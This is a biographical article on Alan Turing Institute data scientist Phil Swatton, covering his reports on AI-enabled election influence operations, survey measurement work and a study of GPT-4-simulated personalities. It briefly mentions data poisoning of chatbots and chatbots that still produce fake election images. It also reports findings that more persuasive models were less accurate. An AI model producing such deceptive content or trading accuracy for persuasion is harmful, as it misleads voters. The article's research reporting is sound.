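# Phil Swatton of the Alan Turing Institute: career, publications and work on AI and elections

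## Education, posts and co-authors

Phil Swatton trained as a political scientist and has worked since 2022 as a data scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). Swatton co-wrote two reports on AI and elections in 2024, and has also published research on language models and on how surveys measure political opinion.

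The UK government founded the Institute in 2015 and provides most of its funding, according to the encyclopedia article *Alan Turing Institute*. One of its research centres, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), aims to inform UK security policy with research on emerging technology, according to *Centre for Emerging Technology and Security*, a profile in Policy Commons, an online library of policy research. CETaS published both election reports in 2024, *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: The Threat to the UK General Election* in May (the May briefing) and *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Safeguarding Future Elections* in November (the November report).

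An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what a target audience believes or does. Without secrecy or deceit, trying to influence people is ordinary politics. In a briefing on threats to British democracy, the House of Lords Library (2026) repeats the government's distinction between open influence, such as diplomacy, and covert interference that aims to weaken institutions. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. If there is no such intent, the content is called misinformation. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a person doing or saying something that did not happen.

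The terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Sam Stockwell gave a parliamentary committee examples from the 2024 general election. Networks linked to the Russian government ran an influence operation, using AI-generated images on Facebook pages to spread pro-Kremlin positions to British voters. Climate campaigners used a deepfake to point out how few questions about the environment came up in the election debates, but it was not disinformation because it was a spoof.

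### Education and early posts

Swatton's *CV*, dated 5 October 2022, gives the fullest account of the years before the Turing. Swatton took a first-class BA in International Relations and Politics at Keele University (2015–2018) and an MSc in Political Science with distinction at the University of Essex (2018–2019). In 2019 Swatton began a PhD in Essex's Department of Government. Essex awarded Swatton a scholarship for each postgraduate degree. In 2017 and 2018 Swatton worked as a mobilisation assistant for the Labour Party and as an employed intern in the office of Gareth Snell MP.

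Swatton's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on the Measurement of Political Ideology*, consists of three papers on political beliefs and party positions. Swatton had not finished the degree when the CV was last updated but, according to Swatton's GitHub profile, has since obtained it.

As a doctoral student, Swatton worked as a research assistant to three political scientists at Essex: Filip Kostelka (2020–2021), Royce Carroll (2021) and Roi Zur (2021–2022). All three were also his co-authors on projects still in progress in 2022. He helped run a departmental reading group on public opinion, parties and elections from 2020, and presented work at British, European and American political science conferences in 2021 and 2022.

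Swatton mostly taught research methods. At the Essex Summer School in Social Science Data Analysis, Swatton assisted in 2020 on a course about collecting and managing web data in R, a programming language for statistics. By 2021 Swatton was an instructor on the introductory R course, and in 2022 assisted on two courses in machine learning for social scientists. Swatton was also a senior postgraduate teaching assistant at University College London (UCL) between 2020 and 2022, on modules in research design, quantitative methods and measurement in data science. The exception was a module on political argumentation and persuasion at the University of Suffolk, where Swatton was an occasional lecturer in 2021–2022.

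Swatton's move from a politics department to a data science job was a smaller change than it may appear. His CV lists "Data Science" and "Measurement" first among his research interests, ahead of public opinion and political parties. The list also includes two kinds of statistical modelling applied to political data. Ideal point estimation places voters, politicians or parties on a political scale based on their votes or survey answers, and small area estimation produces figures for places where a survey reached few people.

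### Which part of the Turing

Swatton's website gives the job title "Data Scientist at the Alan Turing Institute" and describes the work as applied research "on or adjacent to deep learning", the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. Swatton's team is not well documented. Swatton does not mention belonging to CETaS on the website, CV or GitHub profile. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) also give only the Institute as their affiliation in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, a preprint on the simulated personalities of language models.

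Swatton was more likely on the staff of the Applied Research Centre (ARC) than of CETaS, a different group at the Institute, though the election reports alone might suggest CETaS. In a job advert, *Data Scientist* (2025), the Alan Turing Institute placed ARC within its Defence and National Security programme and described the centre's task as turning government partners' data problems into research.

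The evidence for ARC is mostly in the Institute's code. Swatton co-wrote technical reports in 2023 and 2024 on three projects whose code sits in ARC repositories:

- a study of similarity between datasets, in the Alan Turing Institute's *ARC Model Similarity Phase 2*;
- work on removing knowledge from language models, in ARC's *Selective Forgetting*;
- a project on choosing between AI models cheaply, which the software index Ecosyste.ms lists as *Low-Cost Model Selection for Transformers*.

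An outsider could contribute to one ARC project. Three in two years, with several of the same colleagues, looks more like a home team.

Swatton's own description of the job also closely resembles a recruitment notice from the year Swatton joined, C2D3's *The Turing* (2022), though nothing connects Swatton to that particular vacancy. In the notice, the Institute sought data scientists to investigate, for defence and security partners, whether a new algorithm suited a given problem, how academic technology performed in real-world use, and what the drawbacks of adopting it might be.

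Swatton most likely wrote for CETaS while working in another part of the Institute, probably ARC. This inference is based on project labels and colleagues, and no staff listing or author note confirms it. The two groups may also have been close within the Institute's organisation, since Stockwell introduced the CETaS election research to Parliament as part of the work of the Institute's "teams working on Defence and National Security challenges".

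Whether Swatton still holds the post in late 2026 is unconfirmed. The website lists the title and has entries dated as late as 27 March 2026, which is reasonable evidence that Swatton held the post that spring, although the biography may have been out of date. The Institute has also been reorganising its defence work. In a July 2026 job advert, the Alan Turing Institute (2026) referred to a Defence and National Security "Grand Challenge" with a new research centre, AI for Data-Driven Advantage. The team may have a different name by now, even if Swatton is still at the Institute.

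### Co-authors

At the Institute, Swatton has worked mainly with two groups of collaborators, one on the election reports and one on the technical reports. *Research*, a publication list on the same website, gives each report's authors (Swatton, 2025). Swatton is the only person in both groups, which is consistent with having joined the CETaS projects from another team.

Sam Stockwell, a Research Associate at CETaS, led the election work. Stockwell was lead author of the May briefing and presented it to journalists at an event recorded in the Science Media Centre's *AI deepfakes and election misinformation*. National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns* also names Stockwell as lead author of the November report. Encompass' author profile, *Sam Stockwell*, lists earlier posts at the research organisation RAND Europe and at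 the Henry Jackson Society, a security think tank where Stockwell studied extremist content online. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash describes Stockwell's interests as national security and the online world, especially countering radicalisation and violent extremism.

Stockwell also wrote two of the four CETaS publications in the series alone: a September 2024 briefing on the UK and European elections and a follow-up a year later, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025). Swatton was the third-named author of the other two. Swatton did not give the press briefing or the evidence to Parliament, so Stockwell's statements about the findings can't be taken as Swatton's.

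Megan Hughes was the second-named author of both reports. Hughes also wrote a CETaS analysis in August 2024, *How Technology can enable Violence Against Women and Girls*, but Hughes's post at CETaS is not clear from it.

The rest of the election team changed between May and November. The fourth author of the May briefing was Katie Bishop, whose full first name appears in the citation for the blog post *AI's Growing Hand in Modern Elections* (2024). The November report's additional authors were A. Zhang, J. Hall KC (King's Counsel, a senior barrister) and a contributor credited only as Kieran.

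J. Bishop, the last-named author of all four technical reports on Swatton's list, is almost certainly James Bishop, not Katie Bishop. The Alan Turing Institute's staff profile *James Bishop* gives his title as Principal Data Scientist in defence and security. J. Knight, who worked on two of the reports, appears to be the Senior Data Scientist in the Institute's profile *Joanna Cameron Knight*, also in defence and security. J. Roberts co-wrote the other two. J. Dymond, E. Dable-Heath and A. Hickey each co-wrote one. Swatton is the first-named author of two of the four, which suggests he played a larger part in them than in the election reports Stockwell led.

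Sarah Mercer and Daniel P. Martin, the co-authors of the preprint on simulated personalities, belong to neither group. Mercer is its first author.

### Main publications

Swatton counts journal articles, technical reports and research reports as published work, so the entries below did not all go through the same kind of review. Political science is mostly a sideline for Swatton, who writes of trying to publish in that field "when my spare time allows". Swatton's sole-authored work is also in that field, so it is the best place to look for Swatton's own arguments rather than a team's.

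| Date | Title | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Social Democratic Party Positions on the EU: The Case of Brexit* | None |
| 2023 | *Model Similarity Phase 2: Dataset Similarity* | J. Knight, J. Bishop |
| 2024 | *Agree to Agree* (on correcting a bias in survey measures of British political beliefs) | None |
| May 2024 | *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: The Threat to the UK General Election* | Sam Stockwell, Megan Hughes, Katie Bishop |
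| 2024 | *Low-Cost Model Selection for Transformers (LoCoMoSeT)* | E. Dable-Heath, J. Roberts, J. Bishop |
| November 2024 | *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Safeguarding Future Elections* | Sam Stockwell, Megan Hughes, A. Zhang, J. Hall KC, Kieran |
| 2024 | *Selective Forgetting in LLMs* | J. Dymond, J. Roberts, J. Bishop |
| 2025 | *Closed-Domain Event Extraction: Literature Review* | A. Hickey, J. Knight, J. Bishop |
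| 2025 (preprint) | *Predictive Modelling Shows Demographics Do Not Predict Vote Choice at the Individual Level* | None |
| 2025 (preprint) | *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* | Sarah Mercer, Daniel P. Martin |

*Agree to Agree* and the Brexit paper come from the doctoral thesis. The remaining thesis paper, *Age Isn't Just a Number*, compares political beliefs across age groups and generations in Europe, and was still a working paper on the 2025 list. Two more working papers date from the Essex years, one with Sarah Wagner on vocational training and voting in Germany, and one with Anam Kuraishi and Roi Zur on how political parties die.

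## The 2024 reports on AI and elections

Swatton co-wrote the May briefing with three others and the November report with five, both under Stockwell's lead. Accounts of the two reports do not list each author's contribution, so the findings and recommendations can only be credited to each team as a whole.

The two teams largely agreed that AI-generated falsehoods had not visibly changed who won an election, but were hurting candidates and leaving voters less sure of what was real. They wanted regulators and ministers to act before the problem grew.

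### The May briefing

The May briefing came out about five weeks before the general election of 4 July 2024, but the team had started work well before the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the election. The briefing draws on case studies, existing research and expert views, according to the blog post *AI's Growing Hand in Modern Elections*.

They found examples of AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, or 17%. Each election counts once, whether it had one fake recording or dozens. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of AI threats to general election* shows that the 112 include elections still to come in 2024, although press reports often describe them all as held since January 2023. By May, there had been little time for cases to appear in many of the upcoming elections, so the share among completed elections was probably higher than 17%.

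The authors compared election results with polling data to judge whether AI had changed any outcome, and found no clear evidence of a significant difference, TechInformed reported. This comparison could detect a large, late swing, but it would miss a small one, because polls are often wrong by a few points, and a gradual one, because the polls would already include it.

The authors were more worried about the harm AI could do without changing an election result. They described voters unable to tell whether content was authentic, deepfakes that stirred up hatred of politicians, and politicians who exploited AI disinformation for their own gain. Fake audio of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, had already spread on X in October 2023. Some of the clips reached 1.5 million views, and Labour complained that X would not take them down.

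The briefing sorts threats in two ways. One is by target: campaign threats aim at voters' views of candidates and issues, information threats at the quality of what voters can find out, and infrastructure threats at the systems and officials that run the election, for example through AI-written phishing emails. The other is by time:

- Before polling, the authors expected smears, deceptive adverts and false claims that a candidate had withdrawn.
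- During polling, they expected fake news articles and false instructions about how, where and when to vote.
- After polling, they expected premature declarations of victory and fabricated evidence of fraud.

The timeline also estimates how much time the authorities have to respond to each threat. It is based on recent elections and academic literature, so it is a planning tool and does not predict how often the threats will occur.

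With so little time left, the team mostly asked for measures that needed no new law. It wanted the Electoral Commission, which regulates UK elections, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, to ask parties for voluntary agreements on their use of AI. It also proposed exercises in which officials, media outlets and social media companies would rehearse their response to a deepfake, and a live collection of AI-generated election material for the government to study.

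### The UK and US elections

The general election was an early test of the May warnings. In a solo paper that September, Stockwell found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in the UK campaign, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections*. Most came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. The Strategist's *AI disinformation*, an account of the same research, attributes the most prominent problems to older features of social media, including the role of influencers.

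The November report added the US presidential election, where it found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation than in elections earlier that year. Smears of candidates were the most common type. Automated accounts with apparent links to Russia pushed falsehoods about the war in Ukraine. Others with apparent links to China amplified conspiracy theories about the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and ran polls on campaign issues to collect demographic information about American voters. Domestic users made most of the fake celebrity endorsements, including one of Trump by Taylor Swift. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarises the report in detail.

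CETaS also commissioned an analysis of how three prominent deepfakes spread. One was a parody video of Kamala Harris, whose spread peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Its ten most influential sharers were all well-known right-leaning Americans who had shared misleading content before, and none looked like a bot. Another video falsely showed a Secret Service agent smiling during an attempt on Trump's life. Its ten most influential sharers included three news providers and a fact-checking organisation. These four had identified it as fake, but their reports still brought it to more people.

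The authors found no measurable effect on the US result. They thought the deepfakes had mostly strengthened what people already believed, including discriminatory views of women.

### Four areas of action

The November report's recommendations cover four areas, which *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) lists as curtailing the generation of false content, constraining its dissemination, counteracting engagement with it and empowering society.

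On the morning of an election, residents could hear a fake recording, in a voice like a local official's, saying that their polling station has closed. Stockwell warned MPs of this kind of trick in January 2025, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, and noted that local contests may be more exposed because fewer fact-checkers watch them.

**Curtailing generation.** The report called for a review of defamation, privacy and electoral law, which might deter some people from making a fake recording. It also called for government bodies to embed provenance records in what they publish. These records are attached to a file and show where it came from and how it has been edited. A journalist could use one to confirm that a council announcement was genuine, but a forger would not attach one to a fake.

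**Constraining dissemination.** Social media companies could search for the recording with detection tools that the government had tested against common benchmarks, and Ofcom would have a code of conduct on disinformation. These measures would be less effective against a recording spread through phone calls or private messages.

**Counteracting engagement.** The authors asked the Independent Press Standards Organisation, a press regulator, to revise its guidance on covering viral disinformation. A local newspaper that followed such guidance would tell readers that the polling station was open without linking to the recording.

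**Empowering society.** Compulsory digital literacy lessons, if they worked, would have taught voters to check such a claim with the council. After the election, platforms would have to give trusted researchers data on the campaign behind the recording to work out how far it had spread.

Most of this would happen too early or too late to help a voter who heard the recording on the morning of the election. On the day, much would depend on quick detection and quick, careful reporting. Swatton and his co-authors also proposed a committee of senior officials, modelled on one in Canada, that could warn the public about serious disinformation. They set a high threshold for warnings so that the committee would not itself interfere in the election, and disinformation about a single polling station would probably not meet it.

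### Could AI have moved votes without anyone noticing?

In the evidence to MPs, Stockwell gave two reasons why AI had not meaningfully affected results in 2024. The first was that there was little AI-generated material compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers. The second was that people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with the message, so the deepfakes reinforced partisan divides and did little to sway undecided voters.

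The first reason is the stronger of the two, but it depends on detected cases, and a good fake may go undetected. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them. The operation came to light because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could see how the operatives were using it. OpenAI could not have seen this if they had run a language model on their own computers.

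The second reason has less support. The analysis of the three deepfakes identified the people who spread them, but not those who watched them, and many of Musk's followers are not committed Trump voters. Reinforcing people's views could also affect an election, since a more convinced supporter may be more likely to vote.

Experiments published since the reports also show that AI can shift the views of people who disagree with it. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, more than researchers typically find for video adverts. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.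 In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

These experiments don't contradict the reports' conclusion about 2024. Talking with a chatbot is very different from scrolling past a fake video, and the participants had agreed to take part. A real campaign would first have to persuade its opponents' supporters to talk to a chatbot. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on generative AI and elections, stresses how hard it is to reach the right people and the limited value of AI for tailoring messages to individuals. Swatton's preprint on predicting votes is consistent with this, finding that demographics are a poor guide to how an individual will vote.

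The reports therefore give good reason to reject a large effect from viral fakes in 2024. Their evidence can't rule out a small effect in a close race, and their reasoning doesn't apply to chatbots that voters choose to consult. The second limitation matters more for future elections. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, expects the next UK general election to take place in conditions "unlike any previous electoral cycle", partly because of chatbots and AI search.

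The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threats to Canada's democratic process* (2025) judged it "very unlikely" that disinformation or AI-enabled cyber activity would fundamentally undermine the next Canadian election, but by "very unlikely" the Centre meant a chance of roughly 10–30%.

### Harm from AI or from alarm about AI?

If AI did not change election results, the case for action depends on its indirect harm, some of which may come from people's fear of AI.

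Two separate counts suggest that AI made up a small part of the false information in 2024. The News Literacy Project, a US education charity, collected about 1,000 examples of misinformation about the presidential election and found generative AI in 6% of them, according to VICE's *Did AI deepfakes change the 2024 US election*. Meta reported that AI accounted for under 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms, though CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* notes that Meta gave few details and that other platforms did not publish full reports. Neither figure measures how many people saw each item or believed it. But the figures come from very different collections, and both fit the view of Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, that AI disinformation was rarer and less effective than widely expected.

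Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies digital communication and elections at Syracuse University, called AI "a red herring" in an interview for Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024). Stromer-Galley still considered AI an issue, but saw bigger problems in American elections.

CETaS partly agreed, warning in May that media coverage was amplifying a small number of cases and making the public more anxious. Alexander Babuta, the director of CETaS, said in November that malicious content and the fear of interference could be "equally damaging to democracy". Two of the cases CETaS described involve no AI-made disinformation. During the UK campaign, people accused a real Reform UK candidate of not existing because a profile picture looked AI-edited, and the candidate received online abuse. In the US, some people claimed that President Biden's televised withdrawal from the race was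 a deepfake because his skin looked the wrong colour.

The May briefing reached the public through headlines about AI threats to the election, and Stockwell told reporters that regulators had to act "before it's too late". The coverage could easily have left readers more alarmed than the 19 cases justified. Stockwell could reply that the briefing said plainly that no result had changed, and that regulators rarely act on a calm assessment. But if alarm does as much damage as Babuta suggested, it should count as a harm of publicising the threat.

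Harassment is the best supported of the indirect harms, and it came from the deepfakes themselves rather than from alarm about them. Stockwell told MPs that several female politicians had felt distressed and "sick" after finding themselves in deepfake pornography, and that such attacks might discourage women from standing for office. A general loss of trust due to AI is the least supported. Stockwell cited social media users who were unsure whether election material was real, which shows that some people were confused but not how many, or whether they came to trust elections less. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, also sees trust falling, but blames a mixture of AI, crudely edited fakes and the algorithms that promote them.

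### Elections since 2024

In the November 2025 follow-up, Stockwell described financial scams that used elections to lure victims, attempts to reduce turnout, and more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk. Some political parties were adding to these problems through their own use of AI. Stockwell also wrote about data poisoning, in which someone plants false material for chatbots to absorb and repeat. The 2024 reports had instead dealt mostly with content that people shared with one another.

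During Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that the election was cancelled and that she was withdrawing, and it urged her supporters not to vote. It was almost exactly the kind of fake that the May briefing had expected before polling. Connolly won by a wide margin, so the result is weak evidence of what such a video could do in a close race. Vijay Rangarajan, the chief executive of the Electoral Commission, thinks a similar video in Britain would "move a significant amount of votes", according to Ball (2026) in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*.

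So far the British evidence is less dramatic. At the local elections in May 2026, the Commission used AI to analyse about three million posts. The system flagged 147 items for staff to check, and they judged ten misleading enough to refer to social media companies or the police. Rangarajan said these had not had "a giant effect". The pilot improves on the earlier counts because the Commission searched a large body of posts instead of waiting for cases to become famous. But Rangarajan did not say how many fakes the system missed, and the number of referrals is of little use without that figure.

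Worldwide totals have kept rising. Gibson (2026) reports in *Surge in election-related deepfakes* that the VPN company Surfshark counted 235 election deepfake incidents in 46 countries, 87 of them in the US. Surfshark relied on news reports, so its total depends on journalists' interest in deepfakes as well as on how many there are.

The tools have not become reliably safer. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute where Ahmed works, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but they still produced fake election images. Most also failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made them themselves.

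### What the UK has adopted

The Elections Act 2022 requires online campaign material to carry an imprint, a label identifying it as election material, but does not require campaigners to say whether they have edited the content. The November report proposed amending section 54 of the Act so that any digitally edited campaign advert would have to carry a provenance record of how it was edited and by whom.

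There is no confirmation that the government has accepted this proposal. The obvious place for it is the Representation of the People Bill, which was still going through the House of Lords at the start of December 2026. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that peers called for a ban on deepfakes of politicians in a debate on the bill, and that ministers refused, saying there is no "reliable" way to tell what is real online.

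That refusal is not a rejection of the CETaS recommendation. The November report also cautioned against broad bans, such as those in Singapore and South Korea, because of the risk to free speech. A provenance rule depends less on detection than a ban does, since honest campaigners would declare their edits. The ministers' objection still partly applies, because a regulator would need a way to catch campaigners who did not declare theirs.

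The legal uncertainty that the authors wanted ministers to review remains. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. Freeman reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime. Mortimer notes that the Online Safety Act would probably cover only sexualised deepfakes of politicians, and that suing for defamation is expensive and the people responsible are often anonymous.

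More has changed outside election law. The Home Office has launched a framework for evaluating deepfake detection tools, with the Alan Turing Institute among its partners. The framework is close to the benchmarks that the November report called for. The Electoral Commission is developing its pilot into a system that would alert candidates within three hours of a significant deepfake appearing, though Rangarajan has said that another body might be better placed to monitor social media. Neither step is clearly a response to the CETaS reports.

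## Research on political opinion and language models

Most of what Swatton has written alone is about measurement. Researchers can't observe a voter's ideology directly, so they ask survey questions about it, and the design of the questions can change the result. In the doctoral thesis *Three Essays on the Measurement of Political Ideology* (2023), Swatton describes setting out to study how globalisation, demographic change and new ideological divides had shaped current politics, and quickly running into problems of measurement.

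### Surveys that invite agreement

Swatton's thesis essay *Agree to Agree*, later a journal article, is about acquiescence bias, the tendency of some people to agree with statements regardless of their content. Many political surveys are vulnerable to it because they use Likert scales. Respondents say how strongly they agree or disagree with several statements, and researchers combine the answers to place each person on a scale, for example from left to right.

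Suppose a researcher records answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The researcher reverses the answers to left-wing statements, so that a 3 counts as a 1, then averages all the answers to get a score from 0 (left) to 4 (right). Ann is a centrist whose tendency to agree makes her answer 3 to every statement instead of 2. Ben is mildly left-wing and has no such tendency.

| | Answer to each left-wing statement | Answer to each right-wing statement | Score with two statements of each kind | Score with four left-wing statements |
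|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the balanced scale, Ann's extra agreement moves her left on two statements and right on the other two, so it cancels out. On the one-sided scale, it moves her left on all four. Her answers are then identical to Ben's, so she gets the same score, and no calculation using those answers can tell them apart.

Swatton expresses the problem with a standard statistical model:

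$$x_{ij} = \lambda_{jc}\eta_{ic} + \lambda_{ja}\eta_{ia} + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s answer to statement $j$, $\eta_{ic}$ is the person's political position, $\eta_{ia}$ is their tendency to agree, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is anything peculiar to that answer. The two $\lambda$ terms, called loadings, measure how strongly position and the tendency to agree affect the answer. The loading for position changes sign between left-wing and right-wing statements, but the loading for the tendency to agree is always positive, so the effect of that tendency cancels only if the scale has statements on both sides.

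In *Agree to agree*, Swatton (2024) showed the effect in real data by comparing two British surveys from almost the same period. The British Social Attitudes survey used only left-wing and authoritarian statements, while the face-to-face British Election Study used statements in both directions. Respondents to the one-sided survey looked more left-wing and more authoritarian. Less educated people tend to agree more readily, so the one-sided survey made them look further left than they were, and better educated people appeared significantly more right-wing. The balanced survey showed no such pattern.

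The proposed correction estimates each person's tendency to agree and removes it from the political answers. This requires contradictory statements, which a one-sided scale lacks, so Swatton took some from elsewhere in the same questionnaire. In May 2018 the British Election Study asked some members of its internet panel whether life is a zero-sum contest and others about their empathy. If someone agrees both that one person's loss is another's gain and that everyone can be a winner, they are probably agreeing out of habit.

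After the correction, the panel's political scores were more evenly spread and the apparent link between education and right-wing views shrank towards zero. Better educated respondents were still less authoritarian, but by a smaller margin. The correction worked better for the zero-sum statements than for the empathy statements, though one version of the model made the results for both sets consistent with the balanced survey.

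The improvement is more modest than a change from "significant" to "not significant" suggests, because the margins of error around the raw and corrected left-right estimates overlapped. The method also assumes that people agree equally readily with statements on every topic. Swatton's results cast some doubt on this, since the empathy answers seemed to show less automatic agreement than the zero-sum ones. Writing statements in both directions would be safer for a new survey.

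Researchers have often used one-sided scales to argue that the average British voter is left-wing and authoritarian. Swatton's results weaken the evidence for that claim but do not disprove it. Even the balanced survey leaned somewhat left, mainly because it had few right-wing respondents.

Differences in how people use a scale also distort answers. Two people may see a party in the same way but place it at different points. Aldrich-McKelvey scaling, a technique from the 1970s, corrects for this. Swatton's *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) proposes a change to the calculation. The main practical benefit is that it keeps respondents the usual method would drop. His later blog post, *Extracting Latent Dimensions Using Metric Unfolding* (2025), explains how to place voters and politicians on one map using ratings of how warmly voters feel towards each politician.

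### Age, Brexit and vote choice

The other two thesis essays use measurement to study political change. In *Age Isn't Just a Number*, Swatton tried to separate three influences on people's left-right positions in Europe: their age, their generation, and events that affect everyone at once. He found evidence that age affects these positions. It was reasonable to assume that generations differ in similar ways across countries, but not that events had the same effect everywhere.

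The essay on Brexit is about a dilemma for social democratic parties, whose supporters often disagree about issues outside economics. After the 2019 general election, some people argued that Labour would have done better with a more pro-Leave position, partly because of where Leave voters lived. Swatton simulated how Labour's votes and seats would have changed as its Brexit position moved. In one simulation, voters preferred the party whose position was closest to their own; in the other, they also considered whether a party was on their side of the issue. Swatton converted votes into seats by assuming a uniform swing, either across the country or within each region.

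The simulation covers only vote choice and turnout, and leaves out the wider effects of changing position. Swatton later argued that such effects can be decisive. In *Public Opinion and the Survey Response* (2025), an essay for the social democratic journal *Renewal*, he criticised Labour for moving towards Reform UK on immigration. He wrote that moving closer to voters can win support but also makes immigration more prominent, and that the voters who care most about the issue already associate it with Reform. He concluded that parties should treat polls as one consideration among many.

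In the preprint *Predictive Modelling Shows Demographics Do Not Predict Vote Choice at the Individual Level*, Swatton (2025) tested how well social background and ideology, the two traditional explanations of voting in political science, each predict an individual's vote. The data came from the British Election Study and a European election study covering 15 countries. He measured ideology by attitudes to redistribution and the EU in the British data, and to seven issues in the European data. He left out how much people liked each party, because saying that people vote for parties they like explains very little.

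In Britain, models based on demographics did little better than guessing that everyone voted for the largest party. Models based on ideology did somewhat better, almost as well as models that used a person's previous vote and constituency information. Swatton's public summary of the preprint gives no accuracy percentages. For comparison, in American surveys from 1952 to 2020, models using only demographic labels correctly predicted 63.9% of choices between the two main parties.

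The words "at the individual level" in the title matter because a large difference between groups can still be a poor guide to how each person votes. If 60% of pensioners and 40% of students vote for a party, predictions based on age would be wrong for four people in ten.

The European results are less clear. Swatton wrote that the British finding generalises to them, but he could not establish which kind of model was better in any of the 15 countries, because the margins of error overlapped. The results did show a similar pattern, in which the accuracy of demographic models roughly matched the largest party's share of the vote, and ideological models could do no better than the combined share of the two largest parties.

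That ceiling is due to smaller parties. Whatever their voters' ideology, a main party usually has more voters with similar views, so the model predicts the main party. In Britain, constituency information helped to identify voters for the Liberal Democrats, Plaid Cymru and the Scottish National Party, but not voters for smaller parties.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Surveys are expensive, and some social scientists hope to replace human respondents with language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text. Mercer and colleagues tested whether a simulated population would have the same personality structure as a real one.

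They repeated a 2004 study by Ashton, Lee and Goldberg, in which 310 people rated how well 1,710 adjectives described them. That study supported HEXACO, a model of personality with six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. The dimensions come from factor analysis, which groups answers that rise and fall together. If people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves sociable, the two words fall into one factor, which the researchers then name. A word's loading measures how closely it follows the factor.

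For the new study, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 310 short biographies, with occupations roughly matching the 2021 census for England and Wales. Each biography included hobbies, two good qualities and one bad one. GPT-4 then played each character, or agent, rating the adjectives on a nine-point scale and explaining each rating.

With six factors, the agents reproduced about half of HEXACO. Honesty, extraversion and agreeableness had clear factors, but no factor satisfactorily matched emotionality or conscientiousness until the team allowed a seventh. The agents' answers were also more uniform than people's. The highest loading was 0.91, compared with 0.66 in the human study, and all 310 agents gave the same answer to seven adjectives, including "homicidal", "sadistic" and "illiterate". The loadings are better evidence of uniformity than the identical answers, because few people would call themselves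 homicidal either.

The team judged the ten-factor solution to be the most reliable. It split emotionality into three parts, concerning gendered words, sentimentality and anxiety. Openness also split, and two factors, which the team named "unheroic" and "unartistic", did not clearly match any HEXACO dimension. Mercer and colleagues took this as a sign that language models organise ideas about personality differently from people. But ten factors will usually divide personality more finely than six, whoever answers the questions. The agents clearly fell short in the six-factor comparison, which is fairer.

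The team may also have made an error in choosing ten factors. They picked the solution with the highest average Cronbach's alpha (0.73), a measure of how well the answers within a factor agree. Some of the rejected solutions had negative alphas, which often happens when researchers do not reverse the answers to words with opposite meanings. In the five-factor solution, "mild" and "forceful" loaded strongly in opposite directions on the same factor, yet its alpha was −0.56. It should have been high if the team had reversed one set of answers. If they did not, ten factors may not be the best solution.

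The agents then took a standard 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. Ignoring the direction of the scales, the average correlation between the questionnaire and the adjective ratings was 0.765, where 1 would be a perfect match. When other models answered the questionnaire as the same characters, the averages were 0.751 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.717 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and only 0.217 for Meta's Llama 3.2, a much smaller model. The more capable models evidently inferred similar personalities from the same biographies, but real people with those jobs and hobbies may not have them.

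The biographies had a large effect on the results. In another population, mostly professionals, GPT-4 had given the characters mild faults such as bad time management, and no honesty factor emerged. When the biographies included more serious faults, honesty was often the first factor the analysis found. At least some of the "personality structure" therefore came from what the researchers had asked GPT-4 to write.

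Individual agents were fairly consistent. The team checked 342 pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "unkind", and 83% of the pairs scored at least 0.75 out of 1 for consistency. Agents with longer biographies tended to be more consistent. Some inconsistencies arose because agents gave both words a flattering meaning. They claimed to be "impressionable" because they were open to new ideas, and "unimpressionable" because others did not easily sway them. Male characters also rejected both "ladylike" and "unladylike", which the team counted as inconsistent, though many real men might do the same.

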